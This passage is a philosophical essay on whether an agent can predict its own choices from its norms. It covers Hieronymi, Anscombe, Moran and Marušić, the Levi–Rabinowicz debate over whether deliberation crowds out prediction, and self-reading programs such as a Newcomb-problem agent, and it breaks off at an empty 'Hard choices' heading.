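# Can an agent know what it will decide because it knows what it should decide?

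## How does predicting a decision differ from making it?

Norm-based self-prediction is the inference from what one should do to what one will do. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person or a computer program. If an agent knows its standards and acts on them, it seems able to foresee its choices without studying its past behaviour. Philosophers of action, decision theorists and logicians have all studied whether it can, often using different terms. The inference makes sense only if we first distinguish predicting a decision from making one.

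A tennis player may expect to lose a match because her opponent has won eight of their last ten meetings. Or she may expect to lose because she has decided to, to protect her sore wrist before a bigger tournament next week. In the first case, her expectation rests on evidence that a loss is likely, and in the second, on what she takes to be reasons for losing. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, uses a similar match and describes evidence and reasons for acting as two routes to the same view of the future.

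### Two questions

Hieronymi distinguishes predicting from deciding by the question each answers. "Will I lose?" is about what is going to happen, and the player's coach could ask the same thing about her. "Shall I lose?" is about what to do, and nobody can ask it about someone else. The coach can ask whether she ought to lose, but his answer leaves the matter open until she decides. Answering "Will I lose?" gives the player an ordinary belief about herself, while answering "Shall I lose?" gives her an intention. A person can have an intention well before taking any action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book.

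Hieronymi points to two earlier discussions of the distinction, Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Stuart Hampshire's *Freedom of the Individual* (1965). Anscombe used the word "prediction" broadly, to cover orders and expressions of intention as well as what she called estimates of the future. She held that an expression of intention differs from an estimate in the justification, if any, that the speaker has for it. Grammar does not distinguish the two. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, discusses the remark "I am going to fail this exam". If someone asks the student why, he may reply that he has failed every other exam in the class, which is evidence, or that he wants to annoy his parents, which is a reason for failing. He may also reply "Because I always do what I want." Speaks points out that this answer, though it sounds like evidence, supports the forecast only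 if the student already intends to fail.

Speaks reads Anscombe as not basing her account of intention on this contrast, apparently because it presupposes the idea of a reason for acting, which she took up later and wanted to explain. This presupposition is a problem for a philosopher trying to define intention, but someone who only wants to tell predictions from decisions can take reasons for acting as given and use the contrast.

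Hampshire started from the difference between speaking about oneself and speaking about others. In an example from a review of his book in The New York Review of Books (November 1965), a psychologist who reports that Oswald wanted to escape has to give his listeners evidence, but nobody can sensibly ask Oswald how he knows that he wants to escape. In *Freedom of Mind* (1967), a lecture he gave in 1965, Hampshire offered an account of reasons that works as a test. Someone who says "I am doing it because it would help my friend" is committed to saying that if he stopped believing it would help, he would become less sure about doing it, at least for a time, and would reconsider.

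Suppose the tennis player hears that next week's tournament is off. If she had decided to lose for the sake of that tournament, she will reconsider. If she had only predicted a loss, the news changes nothing, because it doesn't affect how well her opponent plays. Suppose instead that her opponent turns an ankle in the warm-up. This casts doubt on her prediction but leaves her decision in place, though she may have to pretend more in order to lose.

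The same fact can serve as evidence and as a reason. Hieronymi notes that a player might throw a match because she predicts from her opponent's record that she will lose anyway, and she wants to save her strength. The record is evidence when she uses it to answer "Will I lose?", and it becomes part of a reason when she uses it to answer "Shall I lose?". But on Hieronymi's account, a prediction cannot replace the decision. She imagines that neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime by controlling your thoughts. You believe them, so you predict that you will go. To walk intentionally, you still have to decide to walk, and you will do that by thinking of something in favour of walking, such as the sunshine, without appealing to the evidence about the chip.

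A decision also yields a view of the future, and philosophers disagree about what supports that view. Some think it must rest on evidence of the agent's own reliability, so the player can expect to lose because she generally does what she decides to do. Hieronymi instead favors a default entitlement, an idea she takes from the philosopher Tyler Burge. An agent may move directly from her reasons for acting to a view of what she will do, until something shows her to be wrong. The two questions stay distinct whichever side is right. But if reliability has to be part of the support, anyone who infers what she will do from what she should do is also relying on her track record, whether or not she mentions it.

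### Norms, verdicts and credences

Norms are the standards an agent uses to determine what it should do. They may be a rule, such as "always play to win", a looser set of values, or a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The verdict is the action that the norms single out in a given situation. Under the rule "always play to win", the tennis player's verdict is to play hard whatever the state of her wrist. If her norms put long-term fitness first, the verdict may be to lose, even though the facts are the same.

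A verdict about what to do is different from a decision to do it. Suppose a traveller's rule is to take the cheapest train. Once the railway has published its fares, and provided one train is cheaper than the rest, her rule picks out that train even if she hasn't looked at the fares. She may also look at them, see which train her rule picks out, and buy a more expensive ticket.

A credence is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Predictions often come as credences: going by the record alone, the tennis player might have a credence of 0.8 that she will lose if she plays hard. Credences also help to fix verdicts. Suppose that her utility function puts 10 on being fit for next week's tournament and 3 on winning today, and that losing on purpose is sure to spare the wrist. Suppose also that her credence is 0.9 that the wrist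 would survive a hard match. An agent with a utility function usually multiplies the value of each outcome by its credence and adds up the results, which gives the expected utility of an action:

- playing hard: 0.2 × 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6
- losing on purpose: 10

The calculation narrowly favors losing. If a doctor's report raises her credence in her wrist to 0.98, playing hard is worth 10.4 and becomes the better option. The credences in this calculation are about what would happen if she played hard, not whether she will. She can therefore use a good deal of evidence to answer "Shall I lose?" and still have no opinion about which action she will choose.

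### An agent made of code

This kind of theory is hard to apply to people, because nobody can read a person's norms line by line. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, therefore often work with a program that can read its own source code, the text of the instructions it runs. The code is stored in a file that the program can open like any other. The program's norms are lines in that file, such as a utility function followed by an instruction to take the highest-scoring action. The program may also be able to rewrite the file, including the norms, which is called self-modification. *Self-Prediction* (Oldenquist, 1967) is an early example of a machine being used in the philosophical debate. It describes a machine that receives predictions of its own behaviour on punched cards, and uses it to argue that the difficulties such predictions raise are not peculiar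 to human beings.

The same distinction applies to a program, though it is debatable whether a program has reasons in the way a tennis player does. One part of the code might predict the next output from a log of earlier runs, while another might decide what to do by scoring the available actions and carrying out the highest-scoring one.

A program is deterministic if the same code with the same input always gives the same output. A program that doubles its input always returns 14 for 7, while one that consults a Geiger counter before it answers may give different answers to the same input. Whether people are deterministic is contested. According to The New York Review of Books, Hampshire took determinism to be the doctrine that scientific laws can connect the inputs to a human organism with its outputs. He granted that scientists might one day have such laws, but denied that the laws could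 ever replace the justifications people give for their beliefs and attitudes. For a deterministic program, we already have the laws, because they are its code. The program still has to compare actions to produce its output, so determinism does not turn its decisions into predictions.

An agent that wants certainty about its own code, and not just a good estimate, needs proofs. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms, which are statements accepted at the outset, plus rules for deriving further statements. Here is a very small one:

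- Axiom: 0 is even.
- Rule: from "n is even", derive "n + 2 is even".

A proof is a finite list of statements in which each line is either an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier lines. For example, take the axiom "0 is even" and the rule that adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. Then "0 is even, 2 is even, 4 is even" is a proof that 4 is even, and a computer can check it line by line without understanding what "even" means. A formal system is sound if everything it proves is true. This system is sound, but adding the axiom "3 is even" would make it unsound, because the same rule would then prove that 5 and 7 are even. A sound system may still leave some truths unproved. The number −2 is even, for instance, but this system can't prove it. Logicians reason about programs using systems with much richer axioms, which can express statements such as "this program returns 14 when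 given 7", but "proof" and "soundness" mean the same thing in them.

One might expect a deterministic program with its own source code in front of it to know what it will do. It need not, as three lines are enough to show:

```
p = the 1,000th prime number
if p ends in 1 or 3, go left
otherwise, go right
```

This program takes no input and uses no randomness. The 1,000th prime is 7,919, so it always goes right. But the number 7,919 appears nowhere in the code. If we add an instruction to read the source file first, the program gets a description of the calculation without the result. To get the result, it has to work through the primes or do some other calculation that gives the same answer. Before it does, "I will go right" is already true, but the program has not established it. A sensible credence at that stage would be about 0.5, because primes above 5 end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 in roughly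 equal shares. A proof that the program goes right exists in any formal system with enough arithmetic, but the program has not found it.

The traveller who hasn't looked up the fares is in a similar position, except that she is missing a fact about the railway. The program already has everything that determines the answer and lacks only the time and steps to work it out.

### Planning on one's own later choices

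This matters mainly because a decision now is often only worth making if a later one goes a certain way. Suppose someone must decide today whether to hire a van for £60, and tomorrow whether to get up and load it. If she loads it, the move is worth £200 to her, and if she stays in bed she loses the £60. If her credence that she will load the van is p, hiring it is worth 200p − 60 pounds, which is positive only if p is above 0.3. Unlike the credences in the tennis player's calculation, p is about her own choice. She can decline to think about p, but if she hires the van she is acting as though it were above 0.3.

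Hieronymi says that a person's confidence that her resolve will hold may be a crucial part of her reason for agreeing to testify in court, becoming a whistle-blower or adopting a child. She also gives more ordinary examples, such as predicting whether you are likely to forget your password.

The van hirer might estimate p from evidence. If she has hired a van four times before and loaded it on three of those occasions, 0.75 is a reasonable estimate. Or she might reason that tomorrow, with the van paid for and parked outside, she should load it by her own norms, and that she will therefore do so. This norm-based self-prediction needs four premises and would put p close to 1.

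A program on its first run has no record to consult, only its code and the norms written there. Classic chess programs show how engineers handle this. To choose a move, such a program looks several turns ahead, so it has to assume something about its own later moves. The standard assumption is that it will pick whichever move its scoring rule then ranks highest. This can turn out wrong in detail, because when the later turn comes, the program searches further ahead from the new position and may score the same moves differently.

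## Why would knowing what you should do tell you what you will do?

Suppose a program controls the heating in a house. Its norm is to switch the boiler on at 6:00 if the living room is below 18°C, and otherwise to leave it off. At 5:50 the thermometer reads 14°C. The room can't warm by four degrees in ten minutes with the boiler off, so the program can already write "boiler on at 6:00" in its log without checking what it did on earlier mornings.

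Put generally, for an agent thinking now about a later time to act, the argument is:

1. Uniqueness: the agent's norms single out exactly one action for the situation it will be in.
2. Derivability: the agent can work out which action that is before the time to act.
3. Compliance: when the time comes, the agent will do what its norms then single out.
4. Stability: the agent's norms will be the same then as they are now.
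5. Conclusion: the agent can know now what it will do.

By uniqueness and derivability, the agent can work out the one thing it should do. By stability, that verdict still holds when the time comes to act, and by compliance, the agent acts on it. If all four premises are true, the agent's forecast will be correct. To know that it is correct, rather than be right by luck, the agent must also be justified in accepting the premises. Most of the philosophical dispute is about what could justify accepting compliance.

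### Losing one premise at a time

Uniqueness fails if the house also has an electric heater and the norm only requires the room to reach 18°C by 7:00. The program can work out that either device would do, and it will certainly use one of them, but it can't infer from its norms which one.

Now suppose the norm is to run whichever heating schedule costs least over the coming week, and the program needs until 6:00 to compare the schedules. One schedule is the cheapest, and the program will follow it. But at 5:50 it can't yet compute whether that schedule starts with the boiler on, so derivability fails.

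Compliance fails if a programmer has swapped "on" and "off" in the command to the boiler. The program correctly works out that it should switch the boiler on and writes this in the log, but then sends "off". Stability fails if the owner lowers the threshold to 12°C at 5:55. At 6:00 the program follows its norm and leaves the boiler off, so the log entry is wrong.

People who predict their actions from their norms can be wrong for the same reasons. Nadia has promised to drive her brother to the airport at five on Saturday morning, and her norm is to keep her promises. On Wednesday she concludes that she will drive him. If she has also promised to sit with a sick neighbour at that hour, and has no view about which promise comes first, her norms don't single out one action. If the city has two airports and her brother hasn't said which one he is flying from, only one is the right destination,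 but she doesn't yet know which. She might wake at four, agree that she ought to get up, and go back to sleep, which is weakness of will. Or she might decide on Friday that promises to people who never return a favour don't count, and sleep through Saturday morning without believing she has done anything wrong.

A friend of Nadia's could use the same argument to conclude that she will drive him, since she should and she keeps her word. The friend obviously needs some evidence that Nadia keeps her word, but it is much less obvious that Nadia needs it herself.

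### Practical knowledge

Anscombe thought that people know their own actions in a special way, which she called practical knowledge. Schwenkler's *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* illustrates her view with a woman called Vashti. If we ask Vashti why she is moving her hand, she says that she is cracking an egg, which she is doing to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. An onlooker who watches her hand may eventually infer that she is making breakfast. But her movements only count as making breakfast because she understands them as steps towards it. Anscombe described practical knowledge, in a phrase from Aquinas, as "the cause of what it understands", whereas speculative knowledge, such as the onlooker's, comes from the thing known.

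Marušić and Schwenkler note in *Agency and Evidence* that Anscombe explicitly claimed practical knowledge only for what a person is doing now, but *Anscombe on Practical Knowledge* (2016) argues that on her view we have it of the future and the past as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a passage that supports including the future. If you ask someone why she is doing one thing, she may answer that she is doing another or that she is going to do it, and Anscombe sees no sharp line between the two answers. If you ask Nadia why she is filling the tank on Friday night, she could say "I'm taking my brother to the airport" or "I'm going to take my brother to the airport", and it would make little difference.

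In *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, Hampshire and Hart (1958) applied a similar idea directly to the future. They held that a person can be certain of what he will do because he has decided to do it, and that this certainty differs in kind from certainty based on evidence. If Nadia says "I'll be at the airport by six", she is certain because she has decided to be there, not because of a pattern in her past Saturdays.

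On these accounts, Nadia commits herself to complying when she decides, so she doesn't first have to find out whether she will comply. This explains why it would be odd for her to check her record before telling her brother she'll be there. It also changes the argument, because her knowledge now comes from deciding, whereas the four premises were supposed to show that she could get it from the verdict alone.

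Practical knowledge also has limits. Schwenkler argues that Anscombe's account fits an infinite agent like God better than it fits us, since God's knowledge creates its object out of nothing, while people have to work with material that already exists. He thinks a person can therefore be mistaken about what she is intentionally doing, or do something intentionally without knowing it. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a man making a stack of carbon copies may be succeeding in making every copy legible without knowing it. If this can happen with an action in progress, there is more room for error about an action three days away.

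### From "shall I?" to "will I?"

Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) makes the step from deciding to knowing look less mysterious. Moran's *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004) distinguishes theoretical questions about one's own mind from deliberative ones. Someone who walks into the kitchen and forgets why may ask "What was I about to do?" This question is theoretical, and she answers it by discovering an intention she already had. "What am I going to do now?" is normally deliberative, and she answers it by making a decision. So a person normally answers "What will I do?" by answering "What shall I do?"

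Belief is the model for the idea that knowing what you should do can tell you what you will do. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you think about the clouds, not about yourself. Moran calls this transparency, which he defines as answering a question about your present belief by considering the same reasons that would justify an answer to the corresponding question about the world. He doesn't think logic guarantees transparency, since a person sometimes can or must work out her own attitude from psychological evidence. When she can answer by considering the reasons, that is because she has authority over the attitude and takes responsibility for it.

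Transparency lets Nadia move from "Shall I drive him?" to "I will drive him". The four-premise argument starts a step earlier, with "Should I drive him?", which a person can answer without deciding anything. The compliance premise therefore assumes both that Nadia's decision will agree with her verdict and that she will still act on that decision on Saturday. Moran's account helps support the first assumption, because what she decides on Wednesday is up to her then, but it gives much less support to the second.

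Moran recognizes this difficulty in his discussion of Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who has resolved not to gamble but must keep that resolution the next time he visits the tables. The gambler should be realistic about himself, but he is also responsible for what he does. He ignores his history if he considers only his resolution, but if he goes by that history alone, he treats whether he bets again as someone else's decision.

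### Promising against the evidence

Marušić's *Evidence and Agency* (2015) defends believing that you will do something even when your record is poor. Its main example, which Marušić and Schwenkler use again, is a marathon that allots places by lottery. You have an 80% chance of getting a place. If you get one, and nothing outside your control goes wrong, there is also an 80% chance that you will run. A well-informed bookmaker would offer the same odds on your getting a place as on your running under those conditions.

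You can't treat the chance of getting a place and the chance of following through alike, though. You can sensibly decide to run if you get a place, but you can't decide to run if you run. And if you treat your own follow-through as one more probability, you end up with the odd view that you will run the marathon, though there is a 20% chance that you won't.

Marušić and Schwenkler think you should use the fact that people often drop out when you plan. Because training is hard, you might join a training group or spend the week before the race watching *Chariots of Fire*. You shouldn't use the dropout rate to forecast whether you will run, because you are settling that question yourself. Marušić and Schwenkler also explain why a decision can have some exceptions and not others. Your decision to run may leave room for an injured ankle, since that would give you a reason to withdraw. It shouldn't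 make an exception for simply wanting to stay in bed on the day, which gives you no reason to withdraw.

Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, applies the same idea to promises. When it is up to us whether we do something, our practical reasons for doing it partly determine whether it is rational to believe that we will. Nadia may have missed two of her last five early starts and still rationally believe that she will be up on Saturday, because she has good reason to get up. In *evidence agency and bad faith*, an interview in 3:AM Magazine, Marušić says that an impossible action is not up to us, so our reasons for doing it don't make it rational to believe that we will.

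The runner's belief that she will run can be rational without being knowledge. Marušić and Schwenkler compare her to someone who does a long calculation by hand and gets it right. That person knows the answer only through the calculation, and if she learns that she often makes mistakes in such calculations, she no longer knows the answer, even though she made none this time. In the same way, the 20% chance of failing to run can keep the runner from knowing that she will run. So for people with a known record of lapses, Marušić's view supports a weaker conclusion than the four-premise argument does. They can't know what they will do, but they can reasonably believe that they will do as they should.

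D'Cruz and Kalef (2015) argue in *Promising to Try* that responsible people who see a significant chance of failing typically withdraw the promise to act and promise to try instead. Marušić objects that if promising to try requires you to resist temptation, you are again promising against the evidence, and if it doesn't, you haven't committed yourself to very much.

The dilemma is less troubling when the promise is about particular steps. Nadia could promise to set three alarms and give her brother the number of a taxi firm. She can do both before she goes to bed, when there is little temptation to resist, and he can call a taxi if the alarms don't work. A brother with an expensive ticket might prefer these steps to her word, because he has to rely on her and it isn't much comfort to him that what she does on Saturday is up to her.

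### Does the agent need a track record?

Many people will suspect that Nadia's inference rests on ordinary evidence. White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* describes a friend who has just received a lot of money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. He agrees that saving it would be better. He is saying only what he expects to do, not what he should do, and anyone who knows him would expect the same.

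Even if this man's norms single out saving the money, he has worked this out, and his norms won't change, he still can't conclude that he will save it, because his history is evidence that he won't. But if a bad history can defeat the inference, it seems that the inference depended on a good history all along. In that case, Nadia and her friend both expect her to drive because she usually keeps her word, though Nadia leaves that reason unstated.

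That last step doesn't follow, as the hand calculation shows. Your knowledge of the answer is based on the calculation, not on evidence that you rarely make mistakes, even though evidence that you often make them can take that knowledge away. Hieronymi's default entitlement to rely on one's own agency works in the same way. Nadia still has it, but the gambler has lost it because of his history.

Soteriou's *Determining the Future* gives a further reason to doubt that the agent is relying on evidence. Once someone has decided to do something tomorrow, she plans on the assumption that she will do it. She can drop her plan tonight without learning anything new, but she can't drop a belief based on evidence, such as when the tide will come in, unless her evidence changes. Soteriou says that the agent regards the assumption as one "to be discharged by an action that makes it true". Evidence still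 limits what she can decide. If she knows that the tide will have covered the causeway by noon, she can't decide to walk across it then.

This seems accurate about how people treat their own plans, but it doesn't settle whether they are right to do so, particularly when they are about to spend money on the assumption. Agents with no record are a better test, because the two views should imply different answers for them.

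Suppose a six-year-old makes the first promise of her life, to feed the neighbours' cat for a week. She has no record of keeping promises, and she knows little about how often other children keep promises like this one. If confidence that she will keep her promise has to come from evidence, she should have hardly any. Yet we wouldn't usually call her insincere or irrational for believing that she will feed the cat. The entitlement view explains this easily, because on that view she is entitled to rely on her own agency. The neighbours aren't entitled to rely on her agency in the same way, which explains why they may quietly arrange for someone to check on the cat.

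Suppose an agent starts out treating every possible rate of compliance, from 0 to 1, as equally likely, and then complies every time it is tested. After n tests, its credence that it will comply next time should be (n + 1)/(n + 2), by a rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace. Its credence is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one success and about 0.92 after ten. An agent with a default entitlement instead starts with a credence close to 1 and lowers it if it fails.

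Starting at 1/2 can keep an agent from acting. The van hirer stood to gain £200 from the move, so if the van cost £120, she would need a credence above 0.6 that she would load it. At 1/2 she doesn't hire it, so she never finds out whether she would have loaded it. That gives a new agent a reason to start above 1/2, though it doesn't show that the agent is reliable.

A defender of evidence can reply that a track record is only one kind of evidence. The heating program has no record on its first morning, but it can read its own code. If "on" and "off" are swapped in the last line, a careful reading will reveal it, and finding no error supports compliance better than many successful mornings would. The program may also learn how often programs of its type go wrong. If 30 out of 100 have the swapped command, and it can't tell whether it is one of them, its credence in compliance should be 0.7,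 and even on the entitlement view it would have lost its default confidence.

But the program has to run to read its code, and to trust the reading it has to assume that it ran correctly. It can check this with a second procedure, but then it relies on that one. At some point it has to rely on its own processes without having checked them. This is a good argument that every agent needs some default entitlement. The argument supports an entitlement to rely on one's own reasoning more strongly than an entitlement to assume that one will act on it, because the program can reason perfectly and still send "off" to the boiler.

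I therefore think the entitlement view is right about where an agent's confidence should start, but most of her later confidence should depend on evidence, as the evidential view holds. An adult has usually kept and broken many promises, and her confidence should reflect that record.

 The entitlement matters most for a new agent, or for an old one doing something unlike anything it has done before.

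### Knowing a statement by making it true

Work on agent foundations contains a version of practical knowledge for programs. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) considers a program called agent, which takes no input and outputs 1 or 2. A second program, called world, represents Newcomb's problem by running agent and calculating a payoff. In Newcomb's problem, a player takes either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing 1,000. A predictor puts 1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicts that the player will take that box alone. Output 1 means taking only the closed box, and pays 1,000,000. Output 2 means taking both, and pays 1,000, because the predictor has foreseen it and left the closed box empty.

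As with the prime-number program, the code already fixes the output, but the agent usually doesn't know what that output will be. Nesov points out that statements such as "agent outputs 1" are unusual because the agent usually can't infer whether they are true, but can make them true or false as it likes. It can then know whether such a statement is true because it chose which output to give.

To derive "agent outputs 1", the program would have to prove what its own code does, including that its search for reasons will find a particular argument and act on it. To make the statement true, it only has to do the search. Suppose it proves that if it outputs 1, the payoff is 1,000,000, and that if it outputs 2, the payoff is 1,000. Neither statement specifies which number it will output. Nesov calls the pair a "moral argument" for outputting 1 because the program is written to act on such a proof.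 The program then outputs 1, which makes "agent outputs 1" true even though the program never proved it.

This is close to Anscombe's idea that practical knowledge is the cause of what it understands, and it has the same drawback for forecasting. The heating program derived its action at 5:50 and determined it at 6:00. The van hirer has to pay today for a van she will load tomorrow. She can decide today to load it, but she can predict from that decision what will happen tomorrow only if her norms stay the same overnight and she gets out of bed.

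## Can you predict a decision while you are still making it?

Suppose Nadia works out on Wednesday that she should drive her brother to the airport, and infers that she will, but hasn't yet decided to. Many philosophers think this is impossible, because she can't know what she will decide while she is still deciding. Some of them think she can't even give her decision a probability. The philosopher and decision theorist Isaac Levi coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

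Carl Ginet gave an early argument of this kind in *Can the Will Be Caused?* (1962). He held that deciding means going from not knowing what one will do to knowing it, by making up one's mind. If Nadia already knew what she would decide, she could not take that step. Ginet concluded that decisions have no causes, because if they did, a person could in principle learn the causes and predict her own decision.

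The argument only covers forming a decision. If Nadia decided on Wednesday, she can know on Thursday what she will tell her brother on Friday, because she has already made the decision. The argument also doesn't rule out her friend predicting her decision before she makes it. The conclusion about causes is the weakest part. The prime-number program's output is fully caused, yet the output isn't available to the program until it finishes its calculation. A decision could likewise have causes that the person can't work through before deciding.

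Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates two versions of the thesis. The weak thesis is that an agent who is choosing doesn't give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that she gives them no probability at all, so she can't even think it 70% likely that she will choose a particular one. Rabinowicz lists Ginet among the defenders of the weak thesis. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn are the main defenders of the strong one.

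### Betting on your own choice

Decision theorists often measure credences with bets. Suppose a bet pays 10 if it rains, and you would pay at most 4 for it and sell it for no less than 4. Your betting rate for rain is 4/10, and on this approach your credence in rain is 0.4.

Suppose an agent can do A, which is worth 10 to her, or B, which is worth 8. Without a bet, she would do A. Someone then offers her a bet that costs 6 and pays 9 if she does B. Taking the bet and doing B is worth 11 to her, the 8 from B plus a net gain of 3, so she does that instead. The price you will pay for a bet on rain shows how likely you think rain is, because the bet doesn't affect the weather. Her bet changed what she did, so we can't infer from it how likely she thought B was before the offer.

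Spohn argued in 1977 that a person offered a bet on her own act looks only at the net gain and ignores the odds. Three bets on B illustrate this:

| Price | Prize | Price ÷ prize | B with the bet | Does she take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 0.67 | 11 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 9 | No |
| 97 | 100 | 0.97 | 11 | Yes |

She refuses a bet at 0.67 and accepts one at far worse odds. No betting rate fits both choices, so if credences are betting rates, she has no credence that she will do B.

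Rabinowicz replies that she should only take these bets if she is sure she will then do B. If she pays 97 and then does A, she ends up with 10 − 97 = −87. To prefer this bet to doing A without betting, she has to be about 99% sure that she will do B. For the bet that costs 6, about 86% is enough. So the odds matter after all, unless she is certain that she will act rationally. But if she is certain of that and can work out which act is rational, she is also certain what she will do, which contradicts the weak thesis. In the terms of the four-premise argument, Spohn has assumed derivability and compliance, so his argument that self-prediction is impossible relies on norm-based self-prediction.

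Rabinowicz then repairs the argument so that it doesn't require the agent to be certain of anything. Before the offer she thinks B unlikely, and after it she thinks B likely, so the offer has changed the credence it was supposed to measure. But this also happens with future acts. If someone offers the van hirer a £300 bet that she will load a van tomorrow, she will become more confident that she will. By the same reasoning, she would have no credence today about what she will do tomorrow. Levi rejected that conclusion because he thought people could predict their later choices just as they predict the choices of others. Spohn seems to have entertained it in 1978, but by 1999 he allowed credences about future acts.

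A bet on a future act might motivate the agent when the time comes to act. We can avoid this by imagining that she forgets the bet as soon as she places it, but that doesn't help with an act she is choosing now, because she has no time to forget. Rabinowicz therefore grants that nobody has a betting rate for an act she is currently choosing, but he maintains that she still has a credence about it. A bet is only one way of measuring a credence, and it fails when the offer changes the belief. This seems right. Similarly, a nervous patient has a blood pressure before the doctor measures it, even if measuring it makes it rise.

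Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not influence the agent's choice. Suppose her credence that she will do B is 0.3. She must agree to a price for a bet that pays 10 if she does B, with no idea whether she will have to buy or sell it. At a price of 3, she expects to break even either way. At 4, she expects to lose 1 if she has to buy, and at 2, she expects to lose 1 if she has to sell. If she guards against the worse case, she agrees only to 3, which matches her credence. Since she doesn't know which side she will be on, the agreement gives her no new motive to do B or to avoid it. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely this ignorant, and that other rules for choosing under such ignorance give different results.

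### Levi's argument about idle rules

Levi used bets differently. Suppose the agent can add to her choice a bet on A that pays 5. She now has four options:

- A with the bet: 15 minus the price
- A without the bet: 10
- B with the bet: 8 minus the price
- B without the bet: 8

At any price up to 5, no other option beats A with the bet. She should therefore be willing to pay 5 for a prize of 5, which makes her betting rate for A equal to 1. If that is also her credence, she is certain that she will do A. By the weak thesis, an act isn't one of her options if she is certain she won't do it, so B isn't an option. The same would happen in every choice, so only the best acts would count as options, and a rule to pick the best option would never exclude any. Levi thinks a theory of rational choice must sometimes exclude options, so he rejects the assumption that she has credences about her own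 options.

Rabinowicz objects that being willing to do A and bet on it differs from being willing to bet that one will do A. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but if he isn't sure he will swerve, he should not accelerate. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that this doubt does not arise in his own example. Doing A and betting on it is one of the agent's options, and an option is something she will carry out if she chooses it. If she considers the bet by itself and wonders whether she will do A, she has stopped deliberating about A.

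Levi also says that his claim is more modest than Rabinowicz took it to be. An agent who is choosing may have credences about her options without being incoherent, but she can't use them to calculate what the options are worth, because her rules for choosing would then serve no purpose. She can always be certain that she will do one of the options.

Levi's answer about combined options is fair, but his argument still needs the premise that an option is no longer available once the agent is certain she won't take it. Rabinowicz calls this premise controversial and grants it only for the sake of argument. The agent is certain she won't do B because she compared 10 with 8 and her rule excluded B, so it is odd to treat that certainty as a reason to call the rule idle.

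### Do such credences have any use?

Spohn had a simpler argument, which he thinks makes the strong thesis so plausible. An agent chooses the act she likes most, however likely it is, so a credence about which act she will choose plays no role in the decision. The tennis player's calculation fits this, since it never used a credence that she would play hard. Levi agrees, and calls such credences a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that has no effect.

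Rabinowicz gives two main replies. First, a credence need not disappear just because it is useless. If the agent had good evidence yesterday that she would choose A today, she still has that evidence when she starts to deliberate. Second, the credence may be useful, since there is little point in thinking hard about an unattractive option that she will almost certainly reject. Spohn told Rabinowicz privately that this second reply concerns the process of deliberating, which decision theory isn't meant to describe. If so, Spohn's argument shows that decision theory can do without these credences, but people may still have them.

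Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, argues that deliberation requires credences about one's own actions. To see herself as free to do A, an agent has to believe that deciding on A would cause her to do it. She also needs beliefs about what she will decide, because she reaches a decision by revising them. As A comes to look better than the alternatives, she becomes more confident that she will decide on A, and when she is certain of it, she has decided. Becoming more confident of good weather because it would be better than rain is wishful thinking, but a belief about one's own decision is self-fulfilling, so adopting it provides the evidence for it. Joyce agrees with Spohn that "I will probably do A, so I should do A" is always bad reasoning. He thinks the credences explain how the action comes about but do not justify it.

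Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, objects to the gaps that the strong thesis would leave in a person's credences. Suppose someone thinks at lunchtime that he is 50% likely to order red wine with dinner. On the strong thesis, his credence vanishes when he starts to choose at seven, and he has one again only once he has chosen. Credences are normally supposed to change in response to evidence, but he hasn't learned anything at seven that would explain the loss.

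The gaps would also spread. In another of Hájek's examples, he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence that he will go to Iraq, he can't have one that she will worry. A looser connection has the same effect. Suppose she is 90% likely to worry if he goes to Iraq and 10% likely if he goes to Italy. If his credence that she will worry is 0.5, the probability rules fix his credence that he will go to Iraq:

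(0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5

So while the agent is choosing, he would have to give up his credences about everything that his choice makes more or less likely. Hájek also finds it strange that onlookers could have a credence about the agent's choice when the agent couldn't, since the agent usually has more evidence about it than they do.

### What counts as a credence?

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps like these are normal whenever someone takes time to change her mind. Until lunch, Miss Marple is 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she learns something important, and now she is pacing the garden, thinking. Reporting that she is 75% confident would be misleading, but she doesn't have a new credence yet. One could say that she still has the old one stored in her memory, in which case there is no gap. Liu and Price think many disputes about deliberation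 are, like this one, about what to call a credence.

The comparison is imperfect because Marple has new evidence and Hájek has none when he picks up the wine list. Liu and Price explain the difference with Moran's idea of transparency. Suppose a guesthouse owner asks whether you will have toast this morning, and also whether you expect to order it. The second question sounds odd because, while you are deciding, it repeats the first.

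*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019) applies this diagnosis to Joyce's dispute with Levi. Joyce treats a growing intention to do A as involving a growing belief that one will do A, so in his terminology a deliberating agent has credences about her choice. For Levi, and for Frank Ramsey, who pioneered the measurement of credences by bets, beliefs, unlike intentions, have to fit the evidence. All three can agree that the agent's decision doesn't have to match the evidence about what she is likely to do.

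This largely settles the disagreement between Joyce and Levi. Liu and Price think that while an agent is deliberating, she sets aside any view of her choice that rests on evidence. Whether she has to do so is still open, and it is a substantive question, not a verbal one.

### Hard choices

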